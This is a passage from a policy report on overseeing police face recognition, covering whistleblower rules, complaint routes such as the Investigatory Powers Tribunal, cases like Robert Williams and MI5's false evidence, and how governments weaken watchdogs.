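The recipient could then have seven days to acknowledge the report, as the EU directive requires of employers and regulators, and 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. New evidence should be able to reopen the case. The force would then have 30 days to respond. If anyone missed a deadline, the report would go automatically to a small group of security-cleared members of parliament, so that nobody could stop it by staying silent. The law should also set the security instructions in advance, including where and to whom people may speak.

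Governments can object, with some justification, that automatic delivery would spread very sensitive secrets. According to Fox, agencies would normally brief only eight members of Congress, and only orally, on the intelligence behind the Gabbard complaint. This is a reason to limit who receives the material and how, but the deadline can stay. An investigator could remove the names of sources before delivery and keep an unredacted copy for a judge.

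Whistleblower protection should cover everyone who works with the system, whoever employs them. In one case that the Intelligence Community Inspector General rejected, the complainant alleged that a defence contractor was using top-secret information to make products for foreign armies. The office could not treat the complaint as an urgent concern because the complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community, though it did refer the matter to other investigators. In police AI, the supplier's engineers may be the only people who know that the software keeps faces it should delete. The law should void any contract term that prevents them from reporting this, and every non-disclosure agreement should include a notice of that protection.

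The body that receives a complaint may also have approved the system in question. An employee who thought the approval of a face recognition system was a mistake would then be asking that body to criticise itself, much as Snowden would have been. The law should name a second recipient, such as a judge with no part in approvals, and let the employee choose between the two. Because two recipients could reach conflicting findings, the first to receive a report should normally keep it unless they have a conflict of interest.

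A tribunal should be able to order remedies for reprisal, including back pay and temporary reinstatement while the case continues. Reprisals involving security clearances are harder to remedy, because agencies do not want a judge to force them to trust someone with secrets. In 1988 the US Supreme Court limited outside review of clearance decisions for that reason. One compromise would leave the clearance decision to the agency but let the tribunal order it to pay the person's salary until they find comparable work. Some employees might report a false concern to protect themselves from a deserved dismissal. The employer should therefore win if it can prove that it would have taken the same action without the report, as American law already provides.

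Finally, the law could give a defence to someone who reported to both official recipients, received no answer by the deadline, and then told the public no more than was needed to expose the wrongdoing. Police could reasonably worry that a disclosure would warn a suspect, so the defence could exclude details of current operations. People would rarely need the defence if the recipients met their deadlines.

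## Notice, complaints and court challenges

An officer's colleagues may report an improper face search, but the person whose face the police searched for has the most reason to object and rarely knows about the search. Some of the best-known challenges to face recognition began because an officer let slip that police had used it.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A state examiner used face recognition software to search a database with a blurred still from the security video, and the search returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.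 He learned about the face search because a detective compared the still with him and remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

Prosecutors dropped the case, and Williams sued. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to follow new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because a witness picked the matched face from a line-up. They need independent evidence that connects the person to the crime. The line-up rule deals with the error that led to Williams's arrest. The software returns faces that resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick the matched face because of the same resemblance.

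The police must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. One man's lawsuit led to checks on the cases of people who may never have heard about a face search. But the police carry out the audit themselves, and it excludes anyone they questioned without seeking a warrant.

### Where to complain

Someone in Britain who suspects a scan or a wrong match has four main options.

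| Route | What the person needs | What can result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the police for their data | Proof of identity | A copy of the data, unless the police withhold it to protect an investigation |
| Information Commissioner | Grounds for a complaint | An order to the force or a fine, but no compensation |
| Ordinary courts | Evidence that the police used their data | Damages, or a ruling that the police broke the law |
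| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | A belief that the police used covert methods against them | Compensation, or an order to cancel an authorisation or destroy data |

Few people make much progress with complaints or court challenges. If a passer-by asks the Met for their data a week after a live facial recognition deployment, the force will probably reply, correctly, that it has deleted their face template. Ed Bridges could sue South Wales Police because he had seen the cameras and the force did not dispute his right to bring the case. Going to court is also expensive, and a claimant who loses normally pays the other side's costs.

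The European Court of Human Rights has made it somewhat easier to prove that police used face recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. He said officers told him that face recognition cameras had found him, but he had no document to prove it.

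In *Glukhin v. Russia*, in July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find Glukhin. Russian law did not require them to record its use or show him any record, and the government offered no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It said live facial recognition required the "highest level of justification", and that a peaceful protester's minor offence did not meet that standard. It awarded him €9,800, but Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022 and was unlikely to pay.

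The ruling stops a state from benefiting from its own lack of records, at least when the circumstances point to face recognition, as Glukhin's arrest did. If officers searched for someone's photograph but took no further action, a court would have nothing from which to infer that they had used face recognition.

### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about covert methods used by any public authority and about the conduct of the intelligence agencies. Complaining is free and requires no proof. According to *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (Singh, 2025), a lecture by the Tribunal's former president, complainants often need only say what they believe has happened. The Tribunal then investigates, and the police or agency must give it any documents it requires. In *Clapper*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court turned the plaintiffs away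 because they could not prove surveillance.

When the evidence is secret, the Tribunal can hear it without the complainant or their lawyer. It may appoint its own lawyer, called counsel to the tribunal, who questions witnesses in the closed session, argues for releasing more documents and makes sure the judges hear every relevant argument. This lawyer does not represent the complainant.

A complainant who loses usually learns only that the Tribunal has made "no determination" in their favour. This can mean either that nobody watched them or that the surveillance was lawful. The ambiguity is deliberate, because otherwise a drug dealer could file a complaint to find out whether the police were listening.

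Complaints seldom succeed. The tribunal that handled phone-tapping complaints before 2000 never upheld one, according to the legal scholar Bernard Keenan in Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*. Its successor, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, upheld no complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until Snowden's documents supplied evidence, The Register (2016) reported. It now receives about 450 complaints a year and dismisses the vast majority as "frivolous or vexatious". Singh calls the number of successful complaints relatively small but significant.

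The low success rate of complaints is weak evidence against the Tribunal, because a body that asks for no proof will hear from many people who are not being watched. Its failure to uphold any complaint against the agencies before 2013 is more worrying, because the surveillance that Snowden revealed was already under way.

The Tribunal would probably not hear most complaints about face recognition, because signposted cameras are not covert and a search of custody photographs does not normally need a surveillance authorisation. It would be more likely to hear a complaint about a hidden camera that searched for a particular suspect.

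### Two journalists in Northern Ireland

Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney made a documentary, *No Stone Unturned*, about the 1994 murder of six men in a bar in Loughinisland. It used two documents leaked from the office of the Police Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the police. In August 2018 officers arrested the two journalists and searched their homes. A court later held that the warrants were unlawful. In June 2019 they complained to the Tribunal because they suspected that the warrants were "not the only attempt" to identify their sources.

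The journalists were right. The Tribunal ordered the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) to produce its records, which showed that it had obtained ten pages of McCaffrey's call data in 2013. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *OPEN judgment McCaffrey and Birney* (2024), the journalists had not known about this search. The PSNI's chief constable had also authorised surveillance of a suspected source in 2018, on the day of the arrests, to see whether he met either journalist. It then emerged that the Metropolitan Police had obtained McCaffrey's phone data in 2012, in an earlier leak inquiry.

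In December 2024 the Tribunal ruled that the 2012, 2013 and 2018 authorisations were unlawful. European human rights law allows police to look for a journalist's source only when an overriding public interest justifies it, and nothing showed that the chief constable had applied that test. The Tribunal cancelled all three authorisations and awarded each man £4,000 for the 2018 surveillance, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *McCaffrey and Birney Press Summary* (2024). It awarded no damages for the earlier two, because officers had followed the rules of the time in good faith. It also rejected several other complaints, including one about a request to Apple to preserve Birney's account.

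The Tribunal found things that no ordinary litigant could have found, but it took five and a half years. It has no power to order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs. It saw a need for such a power where an authority persistently disobeys its orders, but left the matter to ministers and parliament.

The documents also exposed surveillance of a third journalist, Vincent Kearney, formerly of the BBC. In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ordered PSNI and MI5 each to pay him £10,000 (*IPT OPEN Judgment BBC Kearney and Moore*, 2026). MI5 had obtained his phone data in 2006 and 2009. The Met had collected more than three months of his call and location data, and kept the data but not the authorisation.

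Under the judgment, an authority must justify an intrusion once a claimant shows that it took place. MI5 asked at a very late stage for time to produce evidence, and the Tribunal refused. PSNI might well have been able to justify some of the searches it made after the murder of a police officer, but it lost on those too because its documents did not show that it had considered the right question. A police force that did not record a proper reason for a face search could lose in the same way.

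The same judgment dealt with a complaint by another journalist, Christopher Moore. The Tribunal considered all the evidence about him in secret and made no determination in his favour. He still can't tell whether anyone investigated him.

### MI5's false evidence

Judges in a closed hearing depend on what the agency tells them. In 2020 the BBC was investigating a violent right-wing extremist, known as X, who was also an MI5 agent. He had abused a former partner, known as Beth, and used his MI5 role to frighten her. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor deny who works for it, but that June its head of communications told the BBC's reporter that X was an agent.

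In January 2022, when the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X, a senior MI5 officer gave evidence that the agency had kept to its policy. When special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who represented the BBC's interests in the closed hearings, asked about this, MI5 repeated its account. It also relied on the statement in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where Beth was suing the agency. The truth came out only because the reporter found his notes and recordings of the conversations, according to *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025), the Divisional Court's summary of the High Court's July 2025 judgment. The court found serious procedural flaws in MI5's own investigations, which had blamed mistakes, and asked for a new one under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

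IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings of that investigation, which reported in July 2026. The officer who had spoken to the BBC knew throughout what he had done, and others in MI5 knew that the agency had departed from its policy. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. MI5 had also twice given IPCO the same false assurance. MI5's lawyers had assumed that staff who supplied facts for the witness statements understood their duty to be candid.

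This failure is more serious than carelessness by a reviewer, because the special advocates had asked the right question. MI5 gave the same false account to the High Court, the Tribunal and the Commissioner, so having three overseers gave no extra protection.

MI5 settled Beth's claim and paid her compensation (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). In November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its staff would not be in the public interest, though it left the police free to send prosecutors any evidence of a crime (The Straits Times, 2026, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*). In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green calls the decision "depressing". One of the court's reasons was that a fine would take money from counter-terrorism, but Green points out that regulators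 fine charities and water companies despite similar effects. He accepts that the court could not simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings.

Since punishment is unlikely, improving the chance of discovering inaccurate evidence matters more. The High Court advised that evidence should come from the person who knows the facts, or should name the people who supplied them. The Tribunal can also ask the Commissioner's inspectors to visit an authority without warning. IPCO's report for 2019 describes a case in which a police force told the Tribunal that it held no relevant information, and inspectors went to its offices, interviewed staff and searched the records. If inspectors had examined X's file in the same way, they might have found the evidence against MI5's account. In a face recognition case, they could examine the search log themselves.

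### Asking a regulator to check the files

EU law gives people a right to ask whether the police hold data about them and what it is, but states can let the police refuse, for example to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection supervisor to check the files. The supervisor must tell the person at least that it has made all the necessary checks.

In Belgium, people could seek access to most police data only through this indirect check. In 2016 the authorities refused a man the security clearance he needed to help set up an event in Brussels, because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. In 2020 he asked the supervisor of police information to get him access to his data. It replied only that it had carried out the necessary checks. He went to court with the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, but the first court held that it had no jurisdiction.

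In case C-333/22, decided in November 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a supervisor makes a binding decision when it closes its check, so the person must be able to challenge that decision in court. The supervisor must also consider whether it can safely tell the person more than the minimum. If it cannot, the court reviewing the decision must be able to see the supervisor's reasons and the evidence behind them, even if the person cannot.

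A court challenge makes the supervisor answerable to a judge, but the claimant still has to argue against a letter that contains almost no information, so the judge may have to find any mistakes alone. The right of challenge would be more useful if a lawyer could see the file, as the British counsel to the tribunal can.

### When notice can wait

Notice would help people find out how to complain or go to court, but the police have good reasons to delay it in some cases, and in others it would be impractical or even harmful.

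Notifying passers-by individually makes little sense, because the police would have to identify everyone in the crowd to write to them. Signs and a public record of where and when each deployment takes place are better. People whose photographs appear among the candidates in a retrospective search are also difficult to notify. The police inspectorate counted about 215,000 searches in a year that returned at least one possible match. Writing to everyone shown would alarm many people whom an operator had rejected within seconds, and could reveal to a suspect's brother that the police were looking for someone who resembled him. Those people should be able to learn of the search if they ask once the investigation is over.

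The case for prompt notice is strongest when a wrong match led officers to stop, question or arrest someone. That person already knows the police were interested in them, so there is usually little secrecy left to protect. An officer could give them a slip at the end of the stop that mentions the match and explains how to complain. If the mistake is discovered later, the force should write to the person within a month.

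Britain sets a higher threshold for telling people about errors under its surveillance laws. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner informs those affected only if an error caused them significant prejudice or harm and disclosure is in the public interest. A breach of their human rights is not enough on its own. The Commissioner's office investigated 11 possible serious errors in 2023 and decided in two cases that those affected should be told. One involved a wrongful arrest and the other the seizure of migrants' phones.

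When the police have correctly identified or followed a suspect, notice can wait for as long as it would warn the suspect or an accomplice, or put a witness at risk. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach to communications data in 2016, requiring notice as soon as it can no longer harm the investigation. The body that approved the search should decide on any delay and reconsider it every six months, with the police giving a fresh reason each time. In Sweden, a prosecutor can eventually decide never to notify the person, which saves work but can make the secrecy permanent even when the risk was temporary. Inquiries into organised crime last for years and reviews take up detectives' time, but a short form would be enough for most renewals. The notice could leave out informants and the positions of hidden cameras.

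### If notice never comes

Some people will never receive notice, for instance because it would expose an informant. A tribunal can still protect them if it accepts complaints without proof, sees the original records and can order the police to delete data and pay compensation. The police must also keep the records long enough for people to complain. If a force deletes its search log after a year, the tribunal will have no log to check when someone complains about an older search.

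Even then, the tribunal would hear only from people who suspected they had been searched. The outside auditor could partly fix this by referring any improper search it found, which the tribunal could examine as if the person had complained. If auditors checked 12,900 searches a year and 1% were improper, they would refer about 130 cases, a manageable addition to the 450 or so complaints the Investigatory Powers Tribunal receives. The tribunal could award compensation in secret and hold it until the person could safely be told.

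The time limit would have to change too. People normally have to complain to the Tribunal within a year of the conduct, although the Tribunal can allow more time. The year should instead start when the person finds out about the conduct. McCaffrey learned of the 2013 search only after he complained in 2019, and could pursue it because PSNI eventually dropped its objection that he was too late.

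## Keeping the overseer independent, funded and able to act

A tribunal or an auditor needs members, staff and a law to apply, and all of these usually come from the government whose agencies it oversees. A government that dislikes an overseer can usually weaken it without abolishing it. In recent years governments have dismissed overseers, cut their staff, legalised what an overseer had forbidden, and left a post empty.

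### Dismissals in the United States

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) after the attacks of September 2001 to check whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy. It has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three. In January 2025 the White House asked the three Democratic members to resign, and President Trump dismissed them when they did not. That left one Republican, and the board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer adopt reports or open investigations in its own name. Its staff could still publish their own work, and released a report on face recognition at airport security in May 2025.

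Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. The statute does not expressly protect members from dismissal, but he reasoned that a board cannot judge the president's agencies candidly if the president can fire its members for doing so. An appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

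The Supreme Court then changed the law, ruling on 29 June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The next day the court refused to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the board that protects federal employees, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

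The privacy board's case seems to have continued after both decisions, because James (2026) was still urging the court in November to protect the board's independence, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. LeBlanc and Felten can correctly argue that their board only investigates and advises, while the trade commission takes companies to court, but the June ruling seems to leave little room for that distinction.

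The law did expressly protect inspectors general by requiring the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In late January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 by email without doing either. Eight sued, and in September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could have sent the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

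The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed in January, and in October 2025 that office published its critical review of the FBI's searches. Mass dismissals therefore do not stop every watchdog from publishing criticism. They may make the remaining inspectors general more cautious, but that is hard to measure.

A president can fairly reply that watchdogs are sometimes partisan or ineffective, and that voters hold an elected leader responsible for the whole executive. These are reasons to allow removal for a stated cause, with someone other than the president judging whether the cause exists. The June ruling seems to prohibit this arrangement for agencies within the executive branch, so American legislators who want a lasting overseer would have to place it outside that branch. The president cannot fire the surveillance court's judges, and only Congress can remove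 the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on its behalf.

### A civil-rights office and a phone app

In 2025 American immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. The news site 404 Media revealed it that June. An officer points the phone at someone, and the app compares the picture with about 200 million photographs in government databases, many of them taken at border crossings. It can return a name, nationality and date of birth.

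A database of that size needs a very strict match threshold. If two different people's faces match by chance once in 100 million comparisons, each search will return two wrong faces on average. The app's real error rate is not public. 404 Media reported that in one Oregon case, two scans of the same woman returned two different names, both wrong.

Officers seem to have treated the results as more than a lead. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that the immigration agency treats a match as definitive about someone's status, and that officers may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

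Two months before the app came into use, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly all of the roughly 150 staff in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. The office investigated complaints against the department and, under a 2023 departmental directive, reviewed new uses of face recognition together with the privacy office and the chief information officer. The directive also forbade officers to take enforcement action solely because of a face match.

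The department defended the cuts by accusing the office and two others of obstructing immigration enforcement. After campaign groups sued, it promised to continue the work that statutes require. That promise is weak because the law requires the department to have a civil-rights officer but does not say how many staff the officer must have. The department could therefore comply with too few people to read the complaints.

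There is no sign that the department made the cuts to make it easier to introduce Mobile Fortify. A full staff would have had to examine the app, and people it misidentified could have complained to the office. But the office could not veto the app, so the department might have used it even against the staff's advice. A law can give more protection than this one did by listing the overseer's duties with deadlines, such as answering each complaint within 60 days, so that a court can tell when the overseer has too few staff.

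### Europol's data

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national forces send it, including the contents of seized phones and messages from hacked criminal networks. Its rules let it keep data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. Many of the files were so large that nobody had worked out whose data they contained.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and reprimanded it in 2020. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to sort new data within six months of receiving it and to erase anything not sorted by then. It gave Europol a year to do the same with the data it already held, which the *Guardian* put at four petabytes.

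The order barely took effect because in June 2022, before Europol's year to comply was up, the European Parliament and the member states amended the agency's founding law. Europol now has 18 months to sort new data and can extend that to three years. The amendment also let it keep older data if the countries that had supplied the data asked it to, so Europol could keep much of what the supervisor had told it to delete.

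Legislators are entitled to change the law, and they had begun work on this one before the supervisor's order. Europol also had a practical argument for the change, since sorting the data from a hacked phone network can take longer than six months. The change is much harder to defend for older data, because by July people whose details Europol had kept unlawfully had largely lost the right to deletion they had in January.

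The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the retroactive clauses. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case without considering whether the clauses were lawful, because it found the supervisor had no right to bring it. The supervisor appealed. National legislators could avoid this problem by letting the overseer go to court to defend its own orders, including against a later law. British courts cannot strike down an act of parliament, but the overseer could still ask for a declaration that the act breaches human rights law. British police still hold custody photographs they should have deleted, so a similar retroactive clause is easy to imagine there.

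### An empty post in Britain

Britain had two commissioners under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. One reviewed how long police keep DNA and fingerprints, and the other encouraged public bodies to follow the government's code on surveillance cameras. Since 2021 one person has held both posts, as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

In 2023 the government introduced a data protection bill that would have abolished the Commissioner's role and annual report to parliament, along with the camera code. It argued that oversight was fragmented and that other bodies, chiefly the Information Commissioner, already did the same work. Fussey and Webster (2023), in *Changes to the functions of the BSCC*, agreed that the system needed simplifying but rejected the claim of duplication. They argued that data protection law does not cover all the harm that surveillance does, such as deterring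 people from a demonstration or treating a whole group as suspect. They also doubted that the Information Commissioner was already doing both jobs, because the office had asked for more resources. Stretched public bodies would not take over the training, certification and advice that camera operators relied on without the duty and the money to do so.

The two professors had an interest, because both had held roles in the Commissioner's national strategy and the Commissioner's office had commissioned the report. Webster has since become Commissioner. Their main point still seems right, because the bill moved only the DNA and fingerprint casework, which went to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and made no provision for face recognition.

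The bill fell when parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but the role still lapsed for a time. According to Biometric Update, the camera post had been vacant since August 2024 and the biometrics post for just under a year when Webster took over on 1 November 2025. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their search software was biased. They raised the threshold, then lowered it again within weeks. The Met scanned most of its three million faces while the camera post was vacant.

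A commissioner might not have changed any of this. The role has never included oversight of police images as such, and by law the Commissioner can encourage compliance with the camera code but not enforce it. But the Commissioner reports to parliament, which for over a year had nobody in the post to ask about cameras. Leaving a post empty is also much easier for a government than abolishing it, since ministers do not have to win a vote or explain themselves.

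### The single regulator

The law that the British government promised in November 2026 would replace this arrangement. A new independent body would "consolidate and expand" the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's response to its consultation. It would cover other public bodies as well as the police. The government would write a legal code of practice for the police in consultation with the regulator, and a separate code for businesses. In extreme cases the regulator could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology.

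The government announced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new facial recognition rules, in the King's Speech in May 2026. In July, Lord Foster of Bath, who chairs the House of Lords justice committee, asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why the bill was taking so long and why police had meanwhile moved from vans to fixed cameras. Mahmood replied that a legal basis already existed but that 43 forces, of which about 18 used live facial recognition, needed a consistent framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. The bill had still not reached parliament on 17 November, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner listed the questions that the government's response left open.

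| Webster's question | What the government has announced |
|---|---|
| What will be in the act, and what only in the code? | A regulator and a test for face recognition in the act; no full division |
| How will the law measure necessity and proportionality? | Use must be "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Who decides whether a particular technology works and is acceptable? | Independent testing for bias; no named decision-maker |
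| What will meaningful oversight look like in practice? | Scrutiny, recommendations to ministers, injunctions in extreme cases |
| How will national standards emerge? | The regulator advises, and the government writes the code |
| Who will make businesses comply? | A separate code; no named enforcer |
| Will the regulator have enough resources? | No budget |

Ministers can usually change a code much more easily than an act. If the regulator's right to inspect search logs appears only in the code, a later Home Secretary could narrow it with little debate.

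The government has not announced outside authorisation for any use, though the Home Office asked in its consultation whether some uses should need it. In *Home Office Consultation*, Webster answered that the regulator should approve high-risk uses in advance. Other respondents also proposed tiered schemes. He wanted the law to follow the Investigatory Powers Act, which makes some kinds of surveillance a crime unless the agency meets the legal conditions. He also wanted the regulator to have audit and inspection powers and to report directly to both ministers and parliament. The government has accepted the need for compliance powers, but so far it has mentioned recommendations to ministers and not to parliament.

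An injunction is a strong order because a chief constable who defied it would be in contempt of court, but it is slow and expensive to obtain, and the regulator would need good evidence of a serious breach. Most problems auditors have found are smaller, such as blurred images, missing reasons and photographs kept too long. For these, the regulator needs a power between sending a letter and going to court. The Information Commissioner can already order a force to change its practice without asking a judge first. Unless the bill adds a similar power, the specialist regulator would have weaker tools than the general one.

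A single regulator would be easier for police and the public to deal with, and Webster supports it. But one vacancy would leave everything uncovered, as happened when one person held both commissioners' posts. The new body may also have to advise the forces it inspects. The Home Office's *Options assessment* suggests it could give guidance to law enforcement, which camera operators valued in the old role. But an official who has helped a force plan a deployment may find it awkward to condemn the result, so advice and inspection should at least come from different staff.

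Independent oversight would cost little compared with the technology. Sampling every force's retrospective searches, reviewing searches of passport and immigration photographs, and approving live deployments from fifty vans would take about 18 people. At £60,000 each, they would cost about £1.1 million a year, a tenth of what the government is spending on extra vans. Engineers, inspectors and offices might double that cost.

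### Scotland and Belgium

Scotland and Belgium have had specialised overseers of police data for some years, and both overseers are more independent of the police minister than Britain has promised in its plan.

| | Planned British regulator | Scottish Biometrics Commissioner | Belgian supervisor of police information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Not announced | The King, on the Scottish Parliament's nomination | The lower house of parliament, for six-year terms |
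| Who funds | Not announced | The parliament's own corporate body | Parliament |
| Access to records | Power to monitor compliance, without details | Police must supply information on request | Direct access to police databases and premises |
| Binding orders | Injunction from a court, in extreme cases | Compliance notice, which a court can enforce | Its own orders, including to stop processing or delete data |
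| Reports to | Ministers, for recommendations | The Scottish Parliament | The lower house |

Scotland's 2020 law covers all police images and recordings, and the Scottish Parliament approved a code of practice under it in 2022. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, would support live facial recognition in Scotland, mainly to protect women and children from male violence, and his independence gives that opinion some weight.

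The Scottish office has about four staff and modest powers. In April 2023 Plastow formally required Police Scotland to show that a new system for storing evidence in the cloud complied with data protection law. The answer did not satisfy him, but the system stayed in use. Scotland's CCTV framework is separate from his code and dates from 2011. Liang (2026), in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*, reports that the framework has not kept up with AI analysis and live face recognition. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, reports that by the end of September Plastow had renewed his call for a law on the live use of face recognition.

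Belgium's supervisor has stronger powers and has used them on face recognition. In 2017 the federal police tested cameras at Brussels airport that compared passengers with a watchlist. They stopped the comparisons because of too many false alerts, but part of the system kept processing passengers' faces. The supervisor learned of this in 2019, after the head of the federal police mentioned face recognition at the airport in a magazine interview. The supervisor then ordered a halt, which did not require approval from a minister or a judge.

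The same case shows the limit of strong powers, because for two years nobody told the supervisor there was anything to inspect. Direct access to databases does not help an inspector who does not know which system to open. A duty to notify the supervisor before any trial would have brought the airport cameras to its attention in 2017. The Belgian supervisor can also tell the people it protects too little, which is why the EU's Court of Justice let them challenge its answers in court.

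Britain could combine the two models. Parliament would choose and fund a regulator that could issue its own orders, which the force could appeal. Police would then answer to someone the Home Secretary cannot direct. Ministers already accept this for intelligence agencies, whose warrants need a judge's approval, though they might object to extending it to police.

### When the post falls vacant

A government can less easily leave an approving body vacant than an auditor's post, because the powers that need approval usually cannot be used without it. In Britain, new interception warrants cannot take effect outside emergencies without Judicial Commissioners, so the government has to fill those posts. Cameras could all keep running when the camera commissioner's post fell vacant.

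The law could give the new regulator similar leverage. If the post stayed empty for more than three months, police could continue their existing uses but could not add new databases, new kinds of search or more cameras until someone took it. That would give the Home Office a reason to hurry without holding up a murder inquiry. A government could respond by quickly appointing somebody compliant, which is another reason for parliament to choose the regulator. Police could fairly object that they would suffer for a delay they had not caused. A deputy who takes over automatically, with full powers for up to a year, would prevent most such delays.
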